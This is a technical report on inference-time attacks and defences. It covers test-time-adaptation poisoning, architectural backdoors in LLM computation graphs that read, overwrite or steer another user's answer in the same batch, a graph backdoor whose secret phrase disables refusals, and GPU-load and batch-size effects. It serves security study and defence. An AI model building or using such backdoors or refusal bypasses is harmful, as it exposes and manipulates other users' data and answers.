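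Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacker picks a victim's image in the batch and a wrong label for it, then computes how each pixel of their own images affects the model's score for that label on the victim's image. They change their own pixels slightly to raise that score and repeat, without altering the victim's image. The researchers treat the adapted weights as unchanged during these steps, which saves computation and means that the attacker needn't know which adaptation method the victim uses.

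The tests used standard sets of artificially corrupted photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of trials in which the model assigned the label the attacker wanted, when the model recomputed only μ and σ from batches of 200.

| Test set | 5 malicious images | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (10 classes) | – | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | – | 46.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
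| ImageNet-C (1,000 classes) | 80.8% | 99.5% | 100% | – |

Methods that also update weights were only a little safer. With ten malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six methods Wu and colleagues tried. The attacker could also target all the other customers' images at once, and twenty malicious images raised the error rate on those images from 48% to 79% on ImageNet-C.

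On ImageNet-C, 32 malicious images were enough for nearly 100% success, even with changes too small for a person to notice easily. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded against the chosen image in over 75% of trials and lowered accuracy on the remaining images by only about two percentage points, so it would be hard to detect from overall accuracy.

These figures depend on the attacker knowing the model's current weights and seeing every other image in the batch. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example. An ordinary customer of a shared service would have access to neither the weights nor the other images.

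### Making the statistics harder to move

The obvious defence is to go back to the normalization statistics from training, but this loses the accuracy that adaptation gained. Wu and colleagues tried a weighted average of 60% training statistics and 40% batch statistics. Combined with a model trained to withstand adversarial examples, this lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C to about 20% with 20 malicious images. Using only the training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack shifts the batch statistics most, lowered it further. They concede that an attacker with more images may still succeed. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem altogether, but usually perform worse.

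*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median as a defence. One sufficiently extreme value can move a mean any distance, but the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of all the values. In tests where the attacker knew about the defence, it cut the success rate of the targeted attack from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images in 200, and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images.

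Without an attack, using the median raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Even with the median, attacks with 80 malicious images still succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Park and colleagues kept an ordinary average in the formula for σ because using medians throughout reduced accuracy too much.

The attack was also tested against an existing safeguard in some adaptation methods, which ignore images on which the model is unsure. The malicious images tended to produce confident predictions, so they passed this filter. In batches where 20% of the images were malicious, they still made up at least 15% of those the filter kept.

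### An attacker who cannot see the other images

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the attack by Wu and colleagues was much weaker when adapted to an attacker with less access. This attacker had the original model but not its updated weights, could not see other customers' images, and had to send malicious images during normal service. On CIFAR-10-C, the adapted attack raised the error of TENT, a simple adaptation method, from 19.7% to 26.0%. For two more elaborate methods, CoTTA and ROID, the increase was less than 1.5 percentage points.

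Su and colleagues then designed stronger attacks for the same conditions. Their attacker trains a stand-in model to imitate the live one, using only the live model's answers to the attacker's own requests, and uses it to craft malicious images. These images must resemble normal ones in the network's intermediate layers so that their effect carries over to other people's images. One attack raised TENT's error to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the same model without adaptation. But none of the attacks they tried raised the error of CoTTA or ROID above 21% on this test set. Both methods average the model's weights over time, so a few bad updates have little influence.

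This limited attacker degrades the service for everyone rather than choosing a particular victim's label. The attacker who had precise control in the earlier experiments could see the victim's image, and it is unclear how much of that control is possible without seeing it. But the damage can last longer, because malicious images that change the weights also affect customers in later batches. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the attack to devices that adapt their own copies of a model and periodically merge them. The attack remained effective without access to other users' images, and more frequent merging made it stronger.

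The attack on normalization has no direct equivalent in most chatbots. Language models generally normalize each token separately, so there is no batch average for another input to change. Kasa and colleagues confirmed that the classifiers they examined normalize this way.

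## Model architectures altered to mix requests within a batch

Requests in the same batch normally affect one another only through rounding if the language model has no expert limits and shares no scales or averages across the batch. Küchler and colleagues showed that an attacker can make requests affect one another much more by editing such a model's computation graph, the list of operations that turns inputs into outputs. Once the edited model is in service, the attacker can include a secret trigger in their own request to read or change the answer to someone else's request in the same batch.

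### Backdoors in weights and in graphs

Most research on backdoors concerns weights. An attacker might add a small pattern to some training images and give them all the same wrong label, so that the trained classifier assigns that label to any image with the pattern. If the victim retrains the model from scratch on clean data, the backdoor disappears.

An architectural backdoor is part of the network's computation graph, so it remains when the weights are replaced. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built the first one, for image classifiers, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They connected the input image directly to a late layer through a few operations that produce a large number if the image contains a small checkerboard and a number near zero otherwise. The large number outweighs the layer's normal values. They then retrained three classifiers from scratch on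 photographs of faces, two with backdoors in their weights and one with the architectural backdoor. After retraining, the checkerboard had no special effect on the first two, but it still reduced the third to random guessing.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, extended the method to any trigger the attacker chooses. They built 12 designs, all of which responded to the trigger every time and lost no accuracy on clean images. The median design added nine lines of code and 5.4% to the running time. When 11 computer science students and doctoral candidates searched model code for backdoors, with two minutes for each model, they found 37% of them. Langford and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal because the group was small.

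In both studies, the misclassified image contains the trigger. Küchler and colleagues put the trigger in one request and have it affect another, so the victim's input contains nothing unusual.

### Copying between rows

The numbers in a layer can be pictured as a table with one row per request. An ordinary language model combines numbers only within a row. Graph formats also include operations that copy data within a table, which ordinary models use harmlessly, for example to look up the numbers that represent a token. A backdoor needs only a few of these operations, arranged so that the trigger determines which row they copy.

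Some of the added operations detect the trigger. They read the attacker's row of the key cache, where the model stores numbers about earlier tokens for reuse. They add up the numbers for the start of the prompt and compare the total with the one the trigger phrase produces. The result, t, is 1 if the totals match and 0 if they don't. Those numbers don't change while the model writes its answer, so the backdoor stays active until the answer is finished.

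The remaining operations use t to choose a row. Write a for the attacker's logits and v for the victim's. To let the attacker read the victim's answer, the graph replaces a with

a′ = (1 − t)a + tv

The attacker's logits are unchanged when t is 0 and replaced by the victim's when t is 1. The published version selects a row instead of multiplying, with the same result. Küchler and colleagues call this the "get" attack. The victim still receives the correct answer and has no sign that the attacker received it too.

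The "set" attack copies in the other direction, so the victim receives the model's answer to the attacker's prompt. A wide margin does not protect the victim, because the graph discards the victim's logits. On a server with continuous batching, a victim who joins the batch late would presumably receive the attacker's answer starting partway through.

The "steer" attack leaves the victim's request in place but changes the model's internal numbers for it to push the answer in a direction the attacker chooses. Unlike "get" and "set", which copy only outputs, it can also expose the victim's prompt. The attacker steers the model into repeating the prompt at the start of its answer and can then copy it like any other output.

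### Success rates and side effects

Küchler and colleagues tested steering on three small language models with two to eight billion parameters. For each goal, they trained one or two layers of the model to produce a fixed phrase in response to 100 random texts and recorded how the weights changed. The backdoored model applies that change only when the trigger is present. They did not measure "get" and "set", which always work once triggered.

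The table gives the share of 100 test texts on which steering worked, for the best choice of layers. The figures in brackets are for the unmodified model.

| What the steered answer had to contain | Gemma-2B-IT | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt, after "Your question is" | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| The user's prompt, after a request for context | 93% (8%) | 99% (6%) | 95% (5%) |
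| "sorry", as part of a refusal | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| "report you", as part of a threat to alert a security team | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

On Gemma, the success rate for the threat ranged from 3% to 99% depending on the choice of layers. Reporting the results for the best layers is still fair, because an attacker can try every choice on their own copy before releasing the model.

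An attack counted as successful if the answer merely contained certain words. In one example, a user mentioned a stomach ache, and the steered model's output accused them of inappropriate language several times in a row. Most people would take this for a malfunction. Küchler and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also bias answers in less obvious ways, but these tests used fixed phrases.

The paper reports no benchmark scores for the backdoored models without the trigger. This omission hardly matters for "get" and "set", because the formula returns the original logits when t is 0. Together, these two attacks add 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Steering presumably takes much more space, because the file must also hold the weight changes for a whole layer.

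*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) provides independent evidence that a language model can carry hidden logic without obvious side effects. The researchers, from the security company HiddenLayer, edited the computational graphs of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 so that a secret phrase switches off the model's refusals. The share of harmful prompts that got past the refusals rose from zero to 62% and 70%, while answers took only 1.2% longer. This backdoor affects only the request that contains the phrase.

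An attack across requests also depends on which requests share a batch and in what order. In the published example, the attacker's request is in the first row and the victim's is in the second. If the server shuffled a batch of eight, a single attacker request would have a one-in-eight chance of landing in the row that the detector reads, unless the attacker built a detector that reads every row. Küchler and colleagues concede that an attacker who doesn't control the batches would find it hard to target a particular person. But some attacks, such as sending people to a phishing site, don't require a particular victim.

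### Tracking the flow of data

The same researchers wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that examines a model's graph before deployment and tries to prove that no request can affect another's output. It works on models in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores a model's graph and weights so that different programs can run the model.

The checker gives every user in the batch a number as a label and attaches the label to each element of that user's input. It then goes through the graph one operation at a time and works out whose data could have influenced each new number. A full list of users for every number would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest labels. Data from user 2 starts as (2, 2). Multiplying it by a weight, which belongs to nobody, leaves it at (2, 2). Adding a number from user 5 gives

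(min(2, 5), max(2, 5)) = (2, 5)

If the minimum and maximum labels differ, more than one user had an influence. Later operations can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so they cannot hide the mixture.

The checker can find the backdoor without being given the trigger. The choice of row depends on t, which depends on the attacker's prompt, and the row may come from either user. The output therefore carries both labels, even if no one ever sends the trigger.

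If each output carries only its own user's label, the graph satisfies non-interference, meaning that nobody's output depends on anyone else's input. The check proves this for all possible inputs of the sizes checked, which testing could not do. The proof doesn't cover other sizes, and an attacker could build a backdoor that works only for, say, one length of text. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise operators to check every variant they deploy. A chatbot could need many checks, because the length of the text and the size of the batch change constantly.

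The proof also assumes that the server keeps users' caches apart and that the compiler, the program that turns the graph into instructions for the processor, translates it faithfully. The tools that process the graph may not be reliable. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) point out that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether the default optimizer for ONNX graphs preserves accuracy. According to Schulz and colleagues' summary, accuracy changed in nearly 30% of the classification models that the study optimized. Those changes were accidental, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) concerns attacks that exploit such inconsistencies in compilers. An operator should at least run the checker after converting and optimizing the model. Rounding differences that come from batch size don't appear in the graph, and they remain even if the compiler is faithful.

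The checker can also reject safe graphs, because labels record possible influence. If a graph adds a neighbour's number to a user's and later subtracts it, the neighbour has no effect apart from rounding, but the result keeps both labels. Küchler and colleagues don't say how often this happens. The checker may more often be unable to decide whether a graph is safe, because it lacks rules for some operations and can't handle graphs in which the size of a table depends on the data.

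### Results for public models

In May 2025, Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. They used 519 repositories with permissive licences, which contained 1,680 different model files.

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Proven free of mixing between requests, for one set of input sizes | 361 |
| Mixing found | 269 |
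| Neither | 1,050 |

In all 269 files with mixing, the cause was an operation that computes a quantization scale from the whole batch. The researchers consider this leak unintentional and possibly hard to exploit, and they did not report any deliberate backdoors. But the checker gave no verdict on almost two thirds of the files. The reasons included a failed basic validity test, table sizes that weren't fixed, and operations the checker had no rule for. Some of these models may not process batches at all, and so have no requests to mix.

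Computing requirements are not much of an obstacle for models that the checker can handle. None took more than half an hour to check on a rented cloud server with 32 virtual processors and no GPU. An operator who knows the intended input sizes should get a conclusive result more often than researchers who had to guess them for hundreds of models.

### How a tampered graph could reach a server

The attack requires someone to deploy a graph that the attacker has edited. Küchler and colleagues think code review may deter a rogue employee at a leading AI company. They see the main risk in third parties that convert well-known models to other formats or publish fine-tuned versions.

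Many downloaded models can't carry this kind of backdoor. For a standard architecture, the repository can consist of weights and a configuration file, and the user's own software supplies the graph. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found that 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) came with their own model code. Some of these repositories hold prominent models, because a new architecture often needs code that the standard libraries don't yet have. The researchers give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which users load with the "trust_remote_code" option, allowing the repository's code to run on their machine. The count excludes ONNX files that come without Python code, although these files also contain their own graph.

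Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this trust. An attacker can copy a popular model, alter its code and present the copy as an improvement. The attacker can also take over a respected publisher's account or replace a cached copy of the model.

An attacker who can run Python code on the server may not need a backdoor that leaks data between requests in a batch, because the code has the same privileges as any other local program and could copy customers' data directly. A backdoor in the model's computation graph is more useful when the operator confines the model to a sandbox or accepts only formats that can't contain arbitrary code. The stolen text then leaves the server as a normal answer to a paying customer.

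Existing safeguards are mostly designed to catch other problems. Siddiq and colleagues ran four security scanners on the repositories with custom code, and none flagged anything in the code that runs when a model loads. These scanners mainly inspect stored model files for malicious programs. In its security assessment, the ONNX project (2026) commits to reading untrusted files without memory errors, but loading a file doesn't automatically run ONNX's validity check. Running the check wouldn't help much, since a graph that copies rows between requests can be valid.

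Schulz and colleagues recommend that publishers sign the complete graph and that the industry keep a public register of fingerprints for trusted models. These measures would expose changes to a known file. They would be less useful for conversions, because an honest conversion also changes the fingerprint, and they offer no protection against a malicious publisher. The fingerprint should cover the weights too. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack on an image classifier that changes only the weights, so the clean and altered graphs have the same 49 operations in the same order. Unlike these measures, the data-flow check for mixing between requests doesn't need a trusted original for comparison.

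There is little evidence that anyone has used such a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that a commercial scanner had flagged suspicious structures in ONNX and TensorFlow models on Hugging Face, but that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. The attack across requests also requires someone to serve the uploaded model to several customers at once, including the attacker. If someone downloads the model for private use, the attacker can't join a batch. The most exposed operators are probably hosting companies that offer many community models to the public and rarely have time to examine each one.

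## Server load that changes the order of additions

Even if an operator removes expert limits, shared scales and batch averages, and checks the model's graph for mixing between requests, other people's activity can still affect how the server rounds. Another program on the same GPU can change the order of additions in some models, and a change in batch size can do so in language models. Shanmugavelu and colleagues built a working attack using thread timing, but nobody appears to have shown that an attacker can use batch size to choose a language model's answer.

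### Atomic additions

When threads combine their partial results with atomic additions, the hardware prevents them from overwriting each other's contributions but doesn't guarantee the order.

If three threads held the numbers in the earlier bfloat16 example, the total would depend on whether the thread with the 1 finished first or last. The finishing order depends on when the GPU's scheduler runs each group of threads, and therefore on what else the GPU is doing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that researchers don't fully understand how these schedulers work.

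Graph neural networks rely heavily on such sums. For instance, a graph network might classify a scientific paper by combining information from all the papers connected to it by citations. The number of connected papers varies and they have no natural order, so PyTorch Geometric, a standard library for these networks, adds up their information with atomic operations by default.

### Tuning a workload until the answer flips

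In the external workload attack, the attacker uses the victim's GPU to run a separate process that multiplies k-by-k matrices. This process never accesses the victim's data and affects only the timing of the victim's threads. The attacker controls only k, which is between 1,000 and 10,000.

The attacker fixes an input and a wanted answer, then measures

success(k) = the share of runs that give the wanted answer while the k × k multiplication is running

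The attacker looks for the best k with Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results so far to estimate which setting to try next. It suits this problem because each measurement is slow and noisy. The search takes 100 rounds of 1,000 runs each, so attacking one input can require 100,000 classifications. The attacker needs to see the model's answers, but doesn't need to know its weights or how the scheduler works.

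Shanmugavelu and colleagues first attacked the simple classifier from their reordering test. For inputs near the boundary, the best workload produced the class they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. It had no effect on inputs 2.4 billionths away, where deliberate reordering had also stopped working. A well-chosen workload could still change the output for inputs roughly three times as far from the boundary as ordinary repeated runs had.

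The best matrix size differed between GPU families and varied erratically from one input to the next, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each new input. It is an open question whether a size found on the attacker's own GPU would also work on a cloud server with the same type of GPU.

### A graph network under load

The more realistic test used a ten-layer version of GraphSAGE, a standard graph network, to assign topics to papers in CORA, a small collection of scientific papers and their citations. The researchers trained 100 copies of the model and counted how many of 500 papers each copy classified correctly. They also tested inputs they had altered at random or with methods for making adversarial examples. They considered the workload attack successful if the model misclassified a paper in at least 75% of 1,000 runs.

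The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500 for some of the tests. In the column for ordinary runs, a paper counts as wrong if the model misclassified it even once in 10,000 attempts.

| Change to the input (strength) | Ordinary runs | With the workload attack | Worst order found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Random noise (0.1) | 402 | 389 | 383 |
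| One gradient step (0.1) | 340 | 328 | 321 |
| Repeated gradient steps (0.001) | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| Repeated gradient steps (0.01) | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Targeted, towards the boundary (0.01) | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| Targeted, towards the boundary (0.1) | 293 | 288 | 284 |

On unaltered inputs, the attack reduced the number of correct answers by two out of 405. The reduction was larger on some of the altered inputs, up to 13 answers, presumably because those inputs lay closer to a decision boundary. The pattern is irregular, though. With repeated gradient steps, the workload had an effect at the weakest strength and the two strongest, but not at the two in between.

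The paper's headline figure is a drop in accuracy of up to 4.6%, which its results section attributes to the targeted alteration at strength 0.01. The table shows a smaller drop, from 316 correct answers to 303. That is 2.6 percentage points across the 500 papers, or 4.1% of the originally correct answers.

The results also vary widely between the 100 trained models. The standard deviation around the average of 303 is 21, which is more than the 13 answers lost. An average over 100 models varies much less than the result for a single model, so the loss of 13 is probably real, but the loss on a particular model could be very different. The loss of two answers on unaltered inputs is harder to distinguish from chance.

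The attack was also only moderately reliable. Shanmugavelu and colleagues call the 75% threshold arbitrary. The attack failed when they raised it to 85% and always worked when they lowered it to 20%. Even so, the workload turned mistakes that were too rare to lower the average over 10,000 ordinary runs into mistakes that occurred most of the time.

Two of the paper's six authors worked for Groq, a company that makes an alternative to GPUs, and the paper mentions Groq's chip as one solution to GPU bottlenecks. The authors have published their code, so others can check the result. That would be worthwhile because of the mismatch in the headline figure.

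### Searching for the worst order

The last column of the table comes from a method that searches for a bad order directly instead of relying on repeated runs. The researchers call it a learnable permutation. If a layer has to add up the products S = (w₁x₁, …, w_Mx_M), the method computes

total = sum of the entries of P·S

where P is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that rearranges the list. The method keeps the input and the weights fixed and looks for the P that makes the model's error as large as possible.

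Gradient methods need quantities that can change gradually, but one order of additions can't change gradually into another. The method therefore lets P contain fractions at first, which blend several orders, and adjusts them over 1,000 steps to increase the error. It then converts the result into an actual order and runs the model once more to check whether the answer changes.

In every test on CORA, the result was at least as bad as the workload attack. The researchers describe it as a worst-case bound, but it is unproven because the search can miss the worst order, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable. The search can also pick an order that no real GPU would produce, which would exaggerate the danger. It is more useful as a quick way to find inputs that deserve a closer look.

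### Sharing and partitioning a GPU

Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested how another workload affects the order of additions. They had a GH200, a recent Nvidia chip, add up lists of a million numbers and recorded when each group of threads contributed. They compared the orders with a score that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of runs without any other workload scored between 0.31 and 0.70, so the order varied considerably with no attacker present. Pairs in which only one run shared the chip with a large matrix multiplication scored between 0.32 and 0.73.

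Those ranges are almost the same, but the distribution had one peak without the multiplication and two with it. The workload makes some orders more common than they were, which is what an attacker who wants one particular result needs. It doesn't seem to make the order more random overall.

Cloud operators can divide a GH200 into as many as seven partitions and rent them to different customers. The researchers tried six configurations and found that the order of additions varied more in large partitions than in small ones. But the multiplication ran alongside the victim's sum in a separate stream of work, and the paper describes no test with the attacker and victim in different partitions. It therefore leaves open whether one cloud customer could change the order of additions in another's partition. Capping the chip's power had no noticeable effect.

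Replacing the atomic operations with an operation that always adds in the same order removes the cause of the problem. The researchers did this for their control experiments, but they caution that converting the whole graph library would take substantial work and may slow it down too much.

### Why thread timing matters less in language models

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times. The result was identical bit for bit every time, even though thousands of threads were running at once.

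The post gives two reasons. A language model usually has many sums to do at the same time, so each processor core can do a whole sum by itself. When a sum does have to be split, the kernel can have the cores compute their parts separately and then combine those parts in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. The exceptions include scatter operations, which graph networks use to combine information from neighbours, and one step of training, which doesn't occur when a model is only answering requests.

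Yuan and colleagues had attributed varying answers to the order in which threads execute, and the post quotes their explanation as an example of a common misconception. Their measurements broadly fit the post's account, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware rather than repeated runs under identical conditions.

A neighbour's matrix multiplication should therefore have no direct effect on a typical language model's arithmetic, but it might have an indirect one. If it slows the server down, requests will queue up, and the server may then process them in larger batches. This is speculation, but it would connect Shanmugavelu and colleagues' attacker to changes in batch size, which do affect chatbots.

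That mechanism is easy to reproduce. In another of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, a GPU multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows by a matrix, and then multiplied the first row alone by the same matrix. The two results for the first row differed by as much as 1,669, a small difference given that each number was a sum of 4,096 products, many of them in the hundreds of thousands. The results differed because the GPU switched to a different method when the batch size changed, and the discrepancy was the same on every repetition.

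### How much a changed batch changes an answer

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference would matter little to a customer.

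In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a change of batch size changes a token, counting only the tokens up to the first difference. Across five open models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens changed, mostly where two candidates were almost tied. For the four ordinary chat models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates and was one of the top two at least 94% of the time. For the fifth model, which was trained to reason at length, about 10% of replacements ranked outside the top 50.

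The number format strongly affects how many token choices change with batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a batch of one with a batch of 32 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Of 32,640 token choices, 320 changed in bfloat16, 45 changed in float16, which has three more bits of precision, and none changed in 32-bit arithmetic. The typical disturbance was eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, as expected from losing three bits.

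Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole answers. They varied the batch size and hardware for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems. Over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic, yet the model's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. The 9-point figure for the same model comes from a competition with 30 problems, where each answer is worth more than three points. Overall accuracy can stay stable even when some answers change from right to wrong, if about as many others change from wrong to right.

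The length of an answer can also change a lot. On the 30 competition problems, the length of the reasoning model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16 and did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic. For an ordinary chat model of the same size, the bfloat16 figure was about 200 tokens, so a small early difference can grow more when a model reasons for longer.

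### Could an attacker choose the answer?

As of October 2026, no published work appears to demonstrate that an attacker can steer a language model towards a chosen answer by changing the server's load. The measurements suggest this would be hard.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that an attacker can disturb the logits in only a few ways, because the disturbance comes from the few methods in the kernel library. In one of their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the library used the same method for all three. An attacker who raised the batch size from 16 to 64 would probably have achieved nothing. In another test, on texts of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried had any effect. They warn against relying on this, since a text of 384 tokens was affected at two of the three batch sizes.

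An attacker also has few opportunities. Chu and colleagues tested a hypothetical server that is given the exact location of every flip and corrects only those tokens. An average of 1 to 2.5 corrections per answer was enough to make the answers independent of the batch. A typical answer therefore gives an attacker perhaps one or two chances to change a token, and usually the only possible change is from the most likely token to the second most likely.

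The attack would also need precise timing. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second on a small model with ten requests in progress, which is about 85 passes per second. To change one particular token, an attacker would have to bring the batch to the right size for a single pass of about 12 milliseconds, through a scheduler they don't control, on a server shared with other customers.

The attack is still possible. Because the kernels are deterministic, an attacker with a copy of an open model and the victim's exact prompt could work out in advance which batch sizes lead to which answers. If one of those sizes led to a harmful answer and the server was quiet, the attacker might be able to reach it with a burst of requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* raises the idea that the attacker could also watch their own outputs for clues about the current load. The most promising targets would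 be prompts where a single token decides the outcome, such as a yes-or-no judgment on a borderline case. Long answers have more points where the choice of token could change, but the effect of each change is harder to predict.

The closest thing to such an attack in 2026 exploits software bugs instead of rounding. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, wrote a program that sends language-model servers many valid requests at once and varies their timing. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, including some in which a particular pattern of traffic corrupted another user's answer through the server's cache. They assume the attacker is a customer with no special access, and they do not claim that this attacker can choose whose answer is corrupted or control its content.

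The absence of rounding attacks from their results is no evidence that such attacks are infeasible, because their program wouldn't have found one anyway. When an answer changes, the program checks whether the original token was nearly tied with the new one, and if so it dismisses the change as harmless numerical ambiguity. This makes sense when looking for bugs, since ordinary rounding would otherwise cause many false alarms.

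### A bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes

A bug that depends on batch size can change outputs even when the margin is too wide for rounding to change them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that on Google's TPU chips the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, and this mismatch in precision led them to rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a more serious fault.

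The fault was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, where they would do little harm, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour also changed with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two larger models. It later switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

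A wide margin doesn't protect against this bug, because a token that has been dropped from consideration can't be chosen, however high its logit. An attacker who knew which batch sizes were affected could have tried to cause them, without needing a near-tie in the victim's answer, though nothing in the postmortem suggests that anyone triggered the bug deliberately.

Anthropic also states that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. That statement describes its policy, and it is compatible with a bug that appeared only at some batch sizes. A different bug in the same period sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer texts. After a routine change to load balancing, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.

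The company's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first of the three bugs appeared on 5 August, but the investigation began only in late August, after complaints had accumulated. A deliberate attack on a few customers would presumably produce far fewer complaints.

### Kernels that ignore the size of the batch

If the order of addition stays the same for every batch size, neither an attacker nor ordinary traffic can change an answer by changing the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels with this property, called batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical.

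A language model has three main operations that involve reductions, and each needs a different fix. The simplest operation rescales each token's activations. Its kernel can give every token its own core regardless of the number of tokens, though some cores are idle when there are few. For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one fixed method for all shapes instead of the fastest method for each. In the post's tests, this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

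The third operation is attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. During decode, a long text produces a long sum for a single new token, so the kernel has to split the sum to keep the GPU busy. Standard kernels set the number of pieces according to the batch and divide the sum evenly. For 1,000 earlier tokens and four pieces, each piece has 250 tokens. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the pieces, so their number depends only on the length of the text. With a size of 256 tokens, the same 1,000 tokens make three full pieces and one of 232.

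The kernel must also process earlier tokens the same way whether they come from the cache or the current pass. Otherwise the order of addition would depend on how the server divided the work.

To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines Lab used vLLM to generate 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved attention kernel, so the best batch-invariant version took about 60% longer than the standard kernels. According to the post, the code had not been heavily optimized.

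On 22 September 2025, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on these kernels. By May 2026, both vLLM and SGLang had begun to offer deterministic or batch-invariant modes, according to Chu and colleagues. Operators have to turn these modes on, and a customer of a public service usually can't tell whether the operator has done so.

This overhead gives operators a reason to look for alternatives. One is to run everything in 32-bit arithmetic, but Yuan and colleagues report that this doubles both memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time as the model needs them. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

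MarginGate, Chu and colleagues' system, uses the fast kernels for most tokens and recomputes a token with a deterministic method only when its margin is small. On two ordinary chat models, this made every answer in their tests reproducible while recomputing 15 to 19% of the tokens. On the reasoning model, it had to recompute about half. The threshold comes from trials on sample problems and isn't proven to catch every flip, so an attacker might look for the rare flip above it.

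Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to prefer its first choice more clearly. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the number of flipped tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 54% to 38%. The remaining flips happened at margins as narrow as before, so the training had removed some near-ties without making the others less likely to flip.

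## Inputs and models prepared to give different answers on different machines

An attacker who can't influence a server's load may still know that two machines round numbers differently. Companies often test a model on one kind of hardware and run it for customers on another. Without tampering with the machines, researchers have made images that get different labels on different machines, and have altered models so that they misclassify a chosen image only on a particular type of GPU.

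### Where the difference comes from

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which programs such as PyTorch leave to a library written for the processor in use. These libraries follow a standard called BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), which defines each operation's inputs and outputs but leaves the order of the steps to the library, as long as the result is close enough to that of a textbook method. A typical library cuts large matrices into blocks that fit the processor's cache, multiplies the blocks and adds up the results. Processors with different caches need blocks of different sizes, so the additions happen in a different order.

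Two chips from the same manufacturer can differ in the same way. In the earlier example of the 100 by 100 matrix, the A100 and the H100 ran the same code, but Nvidia's software used a different multiplication kernel on each because their hardware features differ. The A100 returned the largest 32-bit number below 1, and the H100's result was 15 representable numbers lower.

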